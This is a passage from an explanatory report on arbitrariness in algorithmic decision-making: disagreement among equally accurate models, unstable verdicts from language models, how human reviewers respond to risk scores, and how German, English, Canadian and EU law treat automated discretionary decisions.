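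Singh and Castillo compared this agreement with the lowest level that was mathematically possible. For K models, let μ be K times their average error rate, and δ the fractional part of μ. Then:

average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

For P, Q and R, K is 3 and both μ and δ are 0.3, so the minimum average agreement is 1 − (0.81 − 0.21)/3, or 0.8. Their actual average is also 0.8, because each model errs on a different person. If all three had erred on person 1 instead, they would still be 90 per cent accurate but would agree about everyone. For 78 models that were each wrong about 35 per cent of people, roughly the error rate of the models the search started from, the formula gives a minimum of only 54 per cent. The Catalan models agreed far more than such a minimum because they tended to be wrong about the same people.

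That also means the high agreement is no evidence of accuracy. Models that agree 91 per cent of the time but are each wrong about a third of people must often be wrong about the same people.

The models disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off, while people far from it got almost the same answer from every model. A council using a similar tool could therefore expect most contested cases to fall near its own cut-off, and changing the cut-off would probably change which households are affected.

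The study doesn't refute the COMPAS result, because Marx and colleagues searched for any near-best model that would change a person's prediction, while Singh and Castillo compared only the 78 models they had found. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that some other acceptable model might change a prediction on which all 78 agreed. Their requirements on fairness and scoring may also have excluded models that would have disagreed more. They studied only one prison system and one type of model.

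For contested cases, the researchers propose giving each prisoner the lowest score from any model in the pool, because they think doubt should favour the accused. Compared with the starting models, this cut the share of non-recidivists wrongly labelled as recidivists from 43 to 28 per cent, but raised the share of recidivists missed from 17 to 31 per cent. Overall accuracy rose, partly because most people don't return to prison. Like setting a threshold, adopting this rule still means choosing which errors are worse. The researchers defend it only for punitive decisions. In a system that offers help to people at high risk, using the lowest score would deny help in contested cases.

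### How preparation and fairness rules change the result

Records often have gaps that developers have to fill in before training. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) show that the method used to fill them can change the share of people who receive conflicting predictions from equally accurate models. In an income prediction task, the choice of method moved that share from 14 to 24 per cent.

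Ganesh and colleagues found that when the standard for a good model stays fixed, models disagree less on data whose classes are harder to tell apart, because fewer models meet the standard. They proved this, under certain assumptions, for datasets that differ in a single record, and their experiments showed the same trend for larger differences. If developers relax the standard when the task gets harder, more models qualify and disagreement can rise.

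In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) tested three standard calibration methods, which adjust a model's scores after training, on nine credit datasets. Calibration reduced disagreement among models whose probabilities had been systematically off. Among models that were already well calibrated, it could make both the probabilities and the disagreement worse, because the adjustment fitted chance patterns in a small sample. Cavus warns that a lender could exploit this by choosing whichever accepted method produced the result it wanted for a particular applicant.

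Fairness rules can increase arbitrariness too. A rule like Amsterdam's equalises the share of each group that a model wrongly flags, but doesn't determine who those people are. Two models could each wrongly flag 15 per cent of Dutch applicants with no overlap between them. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of the field, cites evidence that fairness constraints can increase multiplicity and that privacy constraints tend to. It also reports the contrary argument that developers can often combine models to reduce disagreement without giving up fairness. The Catalan researchers suspect that their fairness requirement reduced disagreement by ruling out some competing models. The effect therefore depends on whether a constraint removes conflicting models or admits new ones.

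Fairness scores vary between training runs. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research that traced substantial variation in group fairness to randomness in training. A developer who reports a fair result from one run may have found a fair procedure or just been lucky. Even if error rates really are equal across groups, individuals' results may still change if someone trains the model again.

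### Language models that change their verdicts

A large language model can give conflicting answers without any retraining. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested leading models on 500 difficult legal questions, repeating each one 20 times with identical wording. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the models sometimes named different winners for the same question. The paper compares the models to James Shull, a judge who decided a custody dispute by tossing a coin.

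Changes that should not matter can have much larger effects. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the model.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models released in 2024 and 2025 a set of 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, within the range produced by repetition alone. Retelling the same story from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent. The instructions had the largest effect. Structured versions that differed only in where the instructions were placed, or in whether the explanation came before the verdict, produced the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of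 the time. Verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases, particularly those where the model had blamed nobody. For a council, choosing how to word the instructions would therefore be a design choice comparable to choosing among equally accurate models.

Some models are much more consistent than others. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed fewer than 0.3 per cent of its verdicts when asked again, while the related Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5 to 10 per cent. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a model kept 92 per cent of its verdicts after researchers rewrote its instructions, and switching to another model had a larger effect. A fair test has to separate the effect of new wording from ordinary variation, which *JudgeSense* (2026) did by comparing each of 25 models with its own repeated answers. Rewording reduced agreement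 on all four tasks, but the loss was large enough to matter in practice on only two.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites research showing that human moral judgements also shift with the order of scenarios and the wording of questions. Replacing an unstable model with an officer may therefore only change the source of the variation.

As Wang warned, instability isn't a reliable sign of an open choice. It also occurs where there is a correct answer. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) had four models pick the better of two responses, on a benchmark that records which is better. When swapping the order changed a model's pick, its original pick was right 47 to 51 per cent of the time. A figure near half was almost inevitable, since a model that changes its pick must be right in one order and wrong in the other. More informatively, 31 to 40 per cent of the picks that stayed the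 same were also wrong.

### Whether an arbitrary result wrongs the person

Suppose a bank rejects a borrower, who then learns that an equally accurate model would have accepted her. Marx and colleagues think that people in her position should be able to contest the prediction and should have a say in which model the bank uses. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, doubt that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs anyone. Their argument is about hiring and lending, and goes roughly like this:

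1. The most plausible complaint is that the lender's rule serves the lender's own aims less well than another rule would.
2. Lenders don't owe it to borrowers to pursue their own aims efficiently.
3. So an arbitrary rejection does not, by itself, wrong the borrower.

An employer may wrong applicants by ignoring criteria it promised to use, and certainly wrongs them by rejecting them for their race, but the wrong is then the broken promise or the discrimination. Creel and Hellman also consider the principle that like cases should be treated alike. They reply that people are alike only relative to some purpose, so a rule that separates similar borrowers just serves the lender's purpose badly.

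The borrower could answer that she is asking for a reason to reject her rather than someone else, not for efficiency. Accuracy doesn't provide that reason, because the bank would have lost nothing by using the other model. A lottery also selects people without such a reason, and many people consider lotteries fair, but a lottery gives everyone a chance, whereas a fixed model rejects applicants like her every time.

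Creel and Hellman think an arbitrary rule becomes a real wrong when it shuts a person out of a whole sector, which can happen if many employers use the same program, or different programs built from the same data. Suppose five employers each use a program that wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants. If the programs err independently, the chance that all five reject a qualified person is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five employers use one program, it is 1 in 10. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks, and even a rule that serves the employers well may not justify so much harm. Creel and Hellman therefore want decisions to be less uniform, for instance by choosing at random among good models. Other researchers favour having the models vote, or abstaining when the models disagree.

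On this view, the high agreement in Catalonia is only partly good news. Few results there depend on which model the prisons pick. But if hiring programs share mistakes to the same degree, an applicant whom one program wrongly rejects will probably be rejected by the others too, even if every employer buys from a different supplier.

The argument about isolated decisions is weaker for a housing office than for a bank. A council has to act for public purposes and on relevant considerations, and a household can't easily apply to another council, so one arbitrary model may exclude a family from social housing altogether. Ganesh and colleagues describe a proposal by Gur-Arieh and Lee that favours diversity when a question is normative or many organisations decide it, and consistency when the question is factual or only one organisation decides it. The choice between A and B is normative, but only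 one council makes it, so the proposal favours both diversity and consistency here.

### Agreement between models and agreement about values

Two equally accurate models can put the same household's risk of homelessness on opposite sides of the threshold for help, even if every official agrees that high-risk households should get it. Better records might bring the two estimates closer, and what later happens to the household may show which model was right.

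Models can also agree on something that people have good reason to dispute. If 78 models all learned from arrest records, for example, they might agree about everyone and all overrate the risk in heavily policed neighbourhoods. Self-consistency would be perfect, and ambiguity and discrepancy would be zero. Models that learned from officials who always favoured long waits would all put B ahead of A, although putting A first is also defensible.

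Wang's ensemble addresses a different problem, because its formulas differ in the weights that people consider defensible. Retraining a model changes the sample and the random starting point, but may not change the balance of values. The two kinds of disagreement can still coincide. Suppose that in the council's old files, the households in greatest need had usually also waited longest. A model that gives need a weight of 0.4 and one that gives it 0.6 would then reproduce past decisions about equally well, so an accuracy test could not distinguish them. They would still disagree about A and B, and a developer who kept either model would be deciding between A and B, perhaps without knowing it.

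## What reviewers do with a system's answer

Chance differences in how a model is trained can change a person's score, but they change the outcome only if the reviewer responds to the score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested whether admissions officers at a highly selective American university respond in this way. They measured algorithmic sensitivity, their term for how much a reviewer's decision about a person changes when the reviewer sees a more favourable score instead of a less favourable one. Selective admissions suit the question because officers have to assemble a class that serves several competing goals, and no single list of successful applicants is correct.

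### Two scores for one applicant

During the pandemic the university received more applications and fewer test results, so it introduced a model that predicts an applicant's chance of admission from past decisions. Officers see the prediction as a decile from 1 to 10. They can use it to decide which files to read first, or to notice a strong applicant they might have missed, but no score automatically leads to admission or rejection.

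The researchers built two models by the same method, because it would have been unethical to give some applicants a score known to be too low. They trained one on the 2020–21 applicants and the other on those applicants plus the previous year's. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different deciles to 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 people who applied in the next cycle. For each application, a random draw determined which model's decile the officers saw, and nobody told them which model it came from.

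For the applicants about whom the models disagreed, the measure is simple:

algorithmic sensitivity = admission rate when officers saw the higher score − admission rate when they saw the lower score

If officers admitted 40 per cent of applicants in the first situation and 30 per cent in the second, sensitivity would be 10 percentage points. A negative value would mean that they reacted against the score.

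| Model that gave the higher score | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | +0.29 |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | +0.56 |
| Either | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | +0.42 |

The overall difference of 0.42 points has a standard error of 0.33 and a p-value of 0.21, so if the scores had no effect, a difference at least this big would occur about one time in five. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference to who got in.

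### What an average near zero can hide

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not one that an applicant would care about. The university admitted only 5.44 per cent of all applicants, and about 4 per cent of those on whom the models disagreed. A rise from 4.0 to 5.1 per cent would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

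Such a low admission rate also means that many applicants had almost no chance whichever score the officers saw. Lee and colleagues therefore looked separately at 3,561 people who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model. The difference was again small, about half a percentage point, but the margin of error for so few people is roughly two points either way.

The scores were coarse, too. In 45 per cent of the disagreements the models were only one decile apart, and an officer could reasonably treat a 6 and a 7 as the same. If officers were following the score, wider gaps should have mattered more, but the results show no steady pattern. Where Model 1's score was three deciles higher, officers admitted 5.3 per cent of applicants when they saw the higher score and 1.6 per cent when they saw the lower one. (The paper prints this difference with a minus sign, but the admission rates beside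 it and the paper's definition make it positive.) Where Model 2's score was five deciles higher, officers admitted 4.7 per cent of applicants when they saw the lower score and none when they saw the higher one. Chance may explain that reversal, because the five-decile group had only 251 people. The three-decile result is harder to attribute to chance, since it would be unusual even among a dozen comparisons.

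Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. If half the officers trusted the score and the other half distrusted it equally strongly, average sensitivity would be zero even though every officer had responded. Lee and colleagues note that officers may either have paid little attention to the score or have relied on it while sensibly ignoring small differences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for an office where staff depend on the score.

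Admission rates rose with the score on display, but this doesn't show that the scores were meaningful inputs, as Lee and colleagues think it does. They had trained the models to predict the admissions office's decisions, so the rates would have risen with the score even if no officer had looked at it. A comparison group without any score would have shown whether the scores affected decisions.

Officers also read recommendation letters and school reports, which the models never received, and the university expected them to use their own judgement. Staff who had less information, or whose manager disliked them departing from the score, might behave differently. The two models were also trained on the same office's past decisions, so they may have learned to weight its goals in much the same way. The experiment therefore shows how officers respond to a difference that arose by chance in training,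 but not whether housing officers would notice or resist a change in w from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Tasks with a right answer

The admissions experiment showed that officers didn't choose very differently, but it can't show whether they chose well, because no class of students is the correct one. To find out whether reviewers improve decisions, researchers need a task with countable mistakes. Most such research predates 2025, and much of it is discouraging.

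In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector software: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about two disputed kinds of risk tool. Green argues that the policies share two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, by requiring a reviewer anyway, governments make faulty systems look acceptable and shift the blame for harm onto junior staff. His criticism applies to people judging a system's individual answers as it gives them, not to every way people can govern software. He wants institutions to justify a system publicly before they adopt it.

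*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) shows how a reviewer can fail. Participants in Switzerland predicted how American pupils had done in a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each pupil. For each prediction, they received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers matched the two sources' recommendations to within two percentile points and told participants that both sources were typically wrong by 15 to 20 points. Of the 292 participants, 184 could adjust the recommendation and 108 had to accept it.

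Participants who could make adjustments stayed closer to the model's recommendations than to nearly identical ones from humans. This is a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available information contradicts it. They were also less likely to correct badly wrong recommendations than slightly wrong ones, and when they did correct the badly wrong ones, they changed them less. Overall, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, yet they were more confident in their predictions than participants who could change nothing (48 versus 41 out of 100).

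Most participants were students in their twenties with no experience of American schools. They saw the same nine facts that the model used and received no feedback during the experiment, so they had little basis for telling a bad recommendation from a good one. The result is a reason for concern about reviewers who have no information beyond what the software uses, but it may not apply to an officer who has met the family.

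Experienced judges don't necessarily improve on an algorithm's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared American bail judges' overrides with what defendants went on to do. When overriding the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it would have done, while the other 10 per cent did better. An average over all the judges would have hidden that minority.

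These studies suggest that an officer at the housing office may miss a wrong need score, particularly if she has only the form to check it against. They provide little evidence about how well she would choose between A and B once the scores are right.

### When a prediction comes with a recommendation

In bail cases, a risk score predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Recommending detention or release also requires deciding how much risk justifies holding someone who hasn't been convicted.

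Kentucky offers an unusual chance to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a risk score. Its judges already had a risk score for each defendant when, in June 2011, a new policy added recommendations. If the score was low or moderate, the policy advised the judge not to set money bail, a sum that the defendant must post to leave jail. According to the Minneapolis Fed, scores from 0 to 5 counted as low, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The policy therefore advised against money bail for a defendant with 13 points but not for one with 14, though their predicted risks were almost the same.

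Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared how decisions changed in the two groups. Lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent in low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Part of that rise may have come from greater use of the scores, because the policy also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges had previously used them in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, she estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. She also looked at people facing minor charges with no risk factors. Judges could have learned little from these people's scores, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

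Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shifts blame. A judge who releases someone against advice, or without any, bears all the blame if that person is arrested again. If the judge followed a recommendation, some of the blame falls on whoever designed it. The data fit this account, though judges may also have accepted the policymakers' view of how much risk to tolerate. Either way, a policy choice about where to set a threshold changed thousands of decisions that judges were formally free to make as they liked.

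Earlier research found weaker or more uneven effects. A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms based on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people were locked up. This is compatible with Albright's result, because many defendants who have to post money bail do so and go home. The brief also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. An earlier study of Kentucky by Albright (2019), described by Lee and colleagues and The Intercept (2020), found that judges set aside the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. That is objectionable even if nobody knows the right level of acceptable risk, because the level should be the same for both groups.

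An override can also reflect a reviewer's values rather than a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. Lee and colleagues recount from a later version of the study that judges nevertheless remained lenient towards young defendants with high scores. This leniency wasted good predictions if the only aim is to prevent crime, but the judges may also have been considering whether young people are less to blame for what they do, which the score left out.

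### Advice that discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist advice they had been warned about. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) published the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, after a shorter conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The experiment dates from 2023, so it belongs with the earlier evidence.

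The researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Then 1,411 recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring them or lending to them. The professionals' pay depended on how the person they picked had performed. About a third had no software, another third got advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told everyone in this last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

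The warning made no measurable difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Even when the system's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, although always following the advice would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to rely on software, rather than automation bias.

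The advice still affected who got chosen. Participants tended to favour women when they had no software, favoured neither sex with the fair system, and tended to favour men with the generic system. A slight influence in the same direction in every case adds up across a whole list, even for a reviewer who usually ignores the system and may think it has no influence on her.

The fair system did not remove bias about nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode it in part to suit their own preferences. Those preferences still affected choices under the fair system, but their effect was no stronger with either system than without one. In later interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests above their own idea of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.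 Where several options are defensible, whoever writes that guidance would first have to decide which values count.

### Where discretion helped

Reviewers do better when they have information that the software lacks. Lee and colleagues describe two studies of child-welfare hotlines, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that following the screening tool alone would have led to a 20 per cent gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. Staff who looked at each case as a whole cut the gap to 9 per cent. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that hotline staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score they saw was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval.

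De-Arteaga's result is evidence that staff can catch errors, because the displayed score could be compared with a correct one. The smaller racial gap is harder to interpret. It is an improvement if the tool exaggerated the danger to Black children, but it doesn't by itself show that staff investigated the right families.

At Georgia State University, software flagged students who seemed likely to struggle, and specially trained advisers met them and decided what to do. The university randomly assigned 520 students to this programme and 517 to ordinary advising. After four years the first group's grades were 0.16 points higher on average, and after six years its graduation rate was 7 per cent higher. These figures measure the whole programme, including the software and regular meetings, so they can't show how much the advisers' discretion contributed. None of the ten other institutions in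 the trial saw significant benefits.

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for the advisers' own contribution by pairing students with nearly identical records and testing whether the advice each received still predicted how well they did. If it did, either the advisers knew something that wasn't in the records or the advice itself had changed the result. Five of 20 kinds of advice still predicted results, and these made up about two-thirds of everything the advisers did.

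Two-thirds is something of an upper estimate, since passing the test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it. A student who asks for help with next term's timetable probably intends to come back, whatever the adviser says. Three of the five kinds of advice predicted worse results, either because advisers had spotted students in trouble or because the advice did harm. The advisers' notes support the first explanation, because they often mention money problems and personal circumstances. One adviser learned that a student's medical condition made long walks impossible, and arranged classes in nearby buildings.

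That adviser added a fact, as an officer does on discovering that B looks after a disabled neighbour. No one disputed the goal of helping the student to graduate. The study supports giving reviewers time to find out what the file omits, but it offers much less support for letting each reviewer decide how much weight to give waiting time.

### Why reviewers follow, resist or never notice

People stay close to a system's answer partly because of anchoring, the tendency to start from the first number they see and adjust too little. Staff who use RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, agree with its rating 96.8 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of its positive predictions prove correct, according to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). Staff might have reached the same ratings unaided, so this agreement doesn't prove deference. But the screen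 has one button to confirm the rating and another to modify it, and staff don't have to enter their own assessment first. *The impact of AI errors* suggests that this order may encourage them to comply.

Time pressure probably makes anchoring worse. Judges often decide bail in minutes, and Schechtman and colleagues cite research showing that people rely more on algorithms when they have to decide quickly. But haste alone isn't enough to cause strong anchoring. The admissions officers were also short of time, yet the higher score didn't clearly increase admissions, as it should have if they had anchored strongly on it.

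Fear of blame may influence officers more in an open choice than in an ordinary one. An officer who corrects a wrong need score can prove that she was right. If she moves B above A, she can give a defensible reason, but nothing that happens later will prove her right, and A's household may complain. She doesn't have to explain herself if she leaves the ranking alone. A council could therefore find that its officers almost never depart from w = 0.6, even if half of them would have chosen 0.4.

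Showing people a risk assessment can also change how they weigh risk against other considerations, even when it makes their predictions more accurate. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) found this in laboratory experiments, which Lee and colleagues cite. A housing officer who sees a 30 per cent chance of homelessness next to A's name, and no comparable figure for B's eight points of waiting, might start to give need more weight without deciding to.

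Advice from large language models could influence reviewers more than a decile does, because it comes with reasons that a busy reviewer can adopt as her own. Lee and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be more easily swayed in hiring, citing *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which Kyra Wilson and colleagues report that biased recommendations from language models changed people's decisions. The admissions result is a poor guide to how officers would treat a fluent paragraph in favour of A, because it concerns only a single digit on a screen.

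Finally, reviewers can't weigh an alternative that nobody shows them. The admissions officers saw one score per applicant and couldn't know that an equally good model had put the same person three deciles higher. Explaining how a system works doesn't necessarily reveal the alternatives. The recruiters and bankers could see how much importance their system gave to gender, and its advice still shifted their choices, but they never saw the other system's recommendation for the same pair. A housing officer who reads "w = 0.6" at the top of a list is in a similar position unless she can also see there that at 0.4 the flat would go to B.

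## What the law says about automating discretion

No general legal rule requires anyone to tell the officer that B would get the flat at w = 0.4. Some laws on automated decisions apply when an official has discretion, some when no person takes part in the decision, and some when the use of software is risky. Most don't depend on whether several options are defensible, so each kind of law covers only some of the decisions where several are.

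### When the official has discretion

Germany has the most direct rule. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. (An administrative act is a binding official decision in an individual case, such as a permit or a tax bill.)

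An example from *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) helps to distinguish discretion from a margin of assessment. Suppose inspectors who find rotten fruit in a shop may close the shop, fine the owner or publicise what they found. They have discretion over which of these to do, but they must first judge whether the fruit counts as rotten. An authority has a margin of assessment if the courts largely leave that kind of judgement to it, which German courts do only in particular areas.

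Authorities have issued few fully automated acts so far. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) gives two examples, vehicle registration and broadcasting fee notices. The rule for fee notices, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern), also allows full automation only where the authority has no discretion and no margin of assessment.

Section 35a comes closer than any other rule on automation to testing whether a choice is open, but legal discretion can exist where the choice isn't open. A council with discretion over its waiting list has it for every applicant, including C, who wouldn't come first under any defensible weight. German lawyers partly address this by saying that discretion can shrink to zero when the facts leave only one lawful decision, and automation may then be lawful.

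The rule can also fail to cover decisions with several defensible answers. For example, a statute may tell an official to act if there is a "prevailing public interest". Reasonable people will often disagree about whether there is one, but German courts can review the official's answer in full, so legally the official has no discretion. Some scholars think software shouldn't apply such concepts either, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that the legislative history doesn't support reading section 35a so broadly.

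They call it a borderline case when an authority has limited its own discretion through internal rules. For a housing office, this case matters most. If a council's internal rule fixes w at 0.6, its officers may have nothing left to decide about A and B. Allowing automation here would let the council automate an open choice by settling it in advance, while forbidding it would require an officer to sign every letting, even where the council wanted her to add nothing.

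Covilla reports two complaints about section 35a. The first is that German law already accepted decisions that no person makes, such as a permit that takes effect because the authority didn't reply in time. The second is that the section excludes discretion even where software could help analyse complicated facts. The second complaint seems weaker, because section 35a restricts only fully automated acts and doesn't stop officials from using software for that analysis.

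Other German rules are looser. Tax offices may automate an assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle it, and taxpayers can ask for an official by filling in a special field on the return. Bavaria's digital law of 2022 drops the limits in section 35a, but requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly for appropriateness and objectivity, and to offer advice and hearings in person. Under the federal Act, an authority that automates a decision must still consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automated procedure would miss, such as B's care for a disabled neighbour.

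Scholars mostly treat a breach of section 35a as a procedural error, which makes the decision unlawful but not void and sometimes has no consequence. If a program issued a decision that called for discretion, however, the error is substantive and could make the decision void.

Estonia considered the opposite approach. According to Covilla, a draft amendment to its administrative procedure law would have let authorities use expert systems, which follow rules written by people, for discretionary decisions. Internal guidelines would have listed the alternatives available to the system. Critics objected that the draft left out machine learning and ignored cases where human judgement is essential. But leaving out machine learning has an advantage for open choices, because with an expert system somebody would have to write w down.

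Covilla would allow machine learning where discretion consists of spotting correlations and making predictions, such as when deciding which fruit sellers to inspect. Even then, someone has to choose between finding as much rotten fruit as possible and visiting every neighbourhood equally often.

### Fettering and the place of discretion

English and Canadian law has no general ban like section 35a. Courts rely on an older rule against fettering discretion, which forbids officials from treating a policy as if it left them no choice. In the leading English case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. It accepted that an authority with many applications to handle may adopt a policy so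 precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as the authority stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

Under that approach, a council could fix w at 0.6 as long as someone would read a letter about B's neighbour and could act on it. If a program allocated the flats and nobody could depart from its ranking, the council would be fettering its discretion.

McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues from Canadian law that a program can never supply the missing discretion, because the algorithm isn't itself a "site of discretion". The argument runs roughly like this:

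1. Discretion in public law is a duty as well as a power. The official has to form her own view of the case in front of her, for relevant reasons and with an open mind.
2. A program that follows fixed instructions applies a view that somebody formed beforehand, so relying on it alone fetters discretion.
3. A program that varies its answers at random isn't responding to reasons, and officials must not decide arbitrarily.
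4. So where the legislature has called for discretion, people have to exercise it when they choose, design and use the program.

McCann accepts automation where the legislature has left nothing to decide. Vancouver, for example, must issue a dog licence to any owner who supplies the required information and pays, but deciding whether a dog is aggressive enough to need a muzzle takes judgement. McCann also accepts the use of chance where the law prescribes it. British Columbia allocates moose-hunting permits by lottery, so a computer can make the draw without replacing anyone's judgement. By the same reasoning, a council would need legal authority to allocate flats by lottery, and an officer with a duty to use her discretion could not toss a coin instead.

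The argument establishes who must exercise discretion, but its standard for having done so is fairly low. McCann imagines an algorithm that recommends whether an animal charity should let someone adopt a dog. An employee reads what the algorithm highlighted, checks the rest of the form for reasons to disagree, finds none and follows the recommendation. McCann counts this as exercising discretion. A housing officer could do the same with A's file, find nothing unusual and give A the flat without discovering that giving it to B was the other defensible option.

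Canadian courts let tribunals hold meetings of all their members to keep decisions consistent, but superiors can't take attendance or make members come. McCann infers that an agency shouldn't force officials to use an algorithm unless the legislature has said so, or set workloads that officials could meet only by relying on it.

### When no person takes part

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.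 Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the EU's highest court reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies without anyone having to invoke it.

Article 22 applies whether or not a decision involves discretion. It covers a program that rejects an applicant because her income is above a legal limit, even though only one answer is correct. It may not cover the choice between A and B if an officer studies both files before following the ranking. In 2018 guidance, European data protection authorities said that token human review isn't enough to avoid Article 22, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

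The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a less obvious kind of automation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that lenders made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave OQ without an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would say it hadn't decided anything and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

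The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when granting or refusing credit. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse credit in almost all cases. A credit decision can therefore still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if an employee formally makes it.

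Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the criticism that this replaces a fairly objective test, whether a person took part, with one that is harder to prove. A high rate of refusals doesn't prove that lenders relied on the score, since a careful lender who had never seen it might have refused the same people because of the debts that lowered their scores. Showing lenders different scores for the same person, as Lee and colleagues did with admissions officers, would give better evidence, but a rejected borrower can't run that experiment.

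People also have a right to information about the logic of such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that they can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may be enough. B's household might then learn that a need score of 6 instead of 5 would have won it the flat at w = 0.6, by 6.8 to 6.6. But it might not learn that its existing scores would have won at w = 0.4, which it would need to know to challenge the council's priorities.

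A recent fine on Uber shows the limits of asking only whether a person took part in a decision. More than 170 drivers complained through a French human rights group that Uber had cut off their accounts automatically. The Dutch data protection authority, which handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026. According to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended accounts for suspected fraud and when it deactivated them, temporarily or permanently, for low customer ratings.

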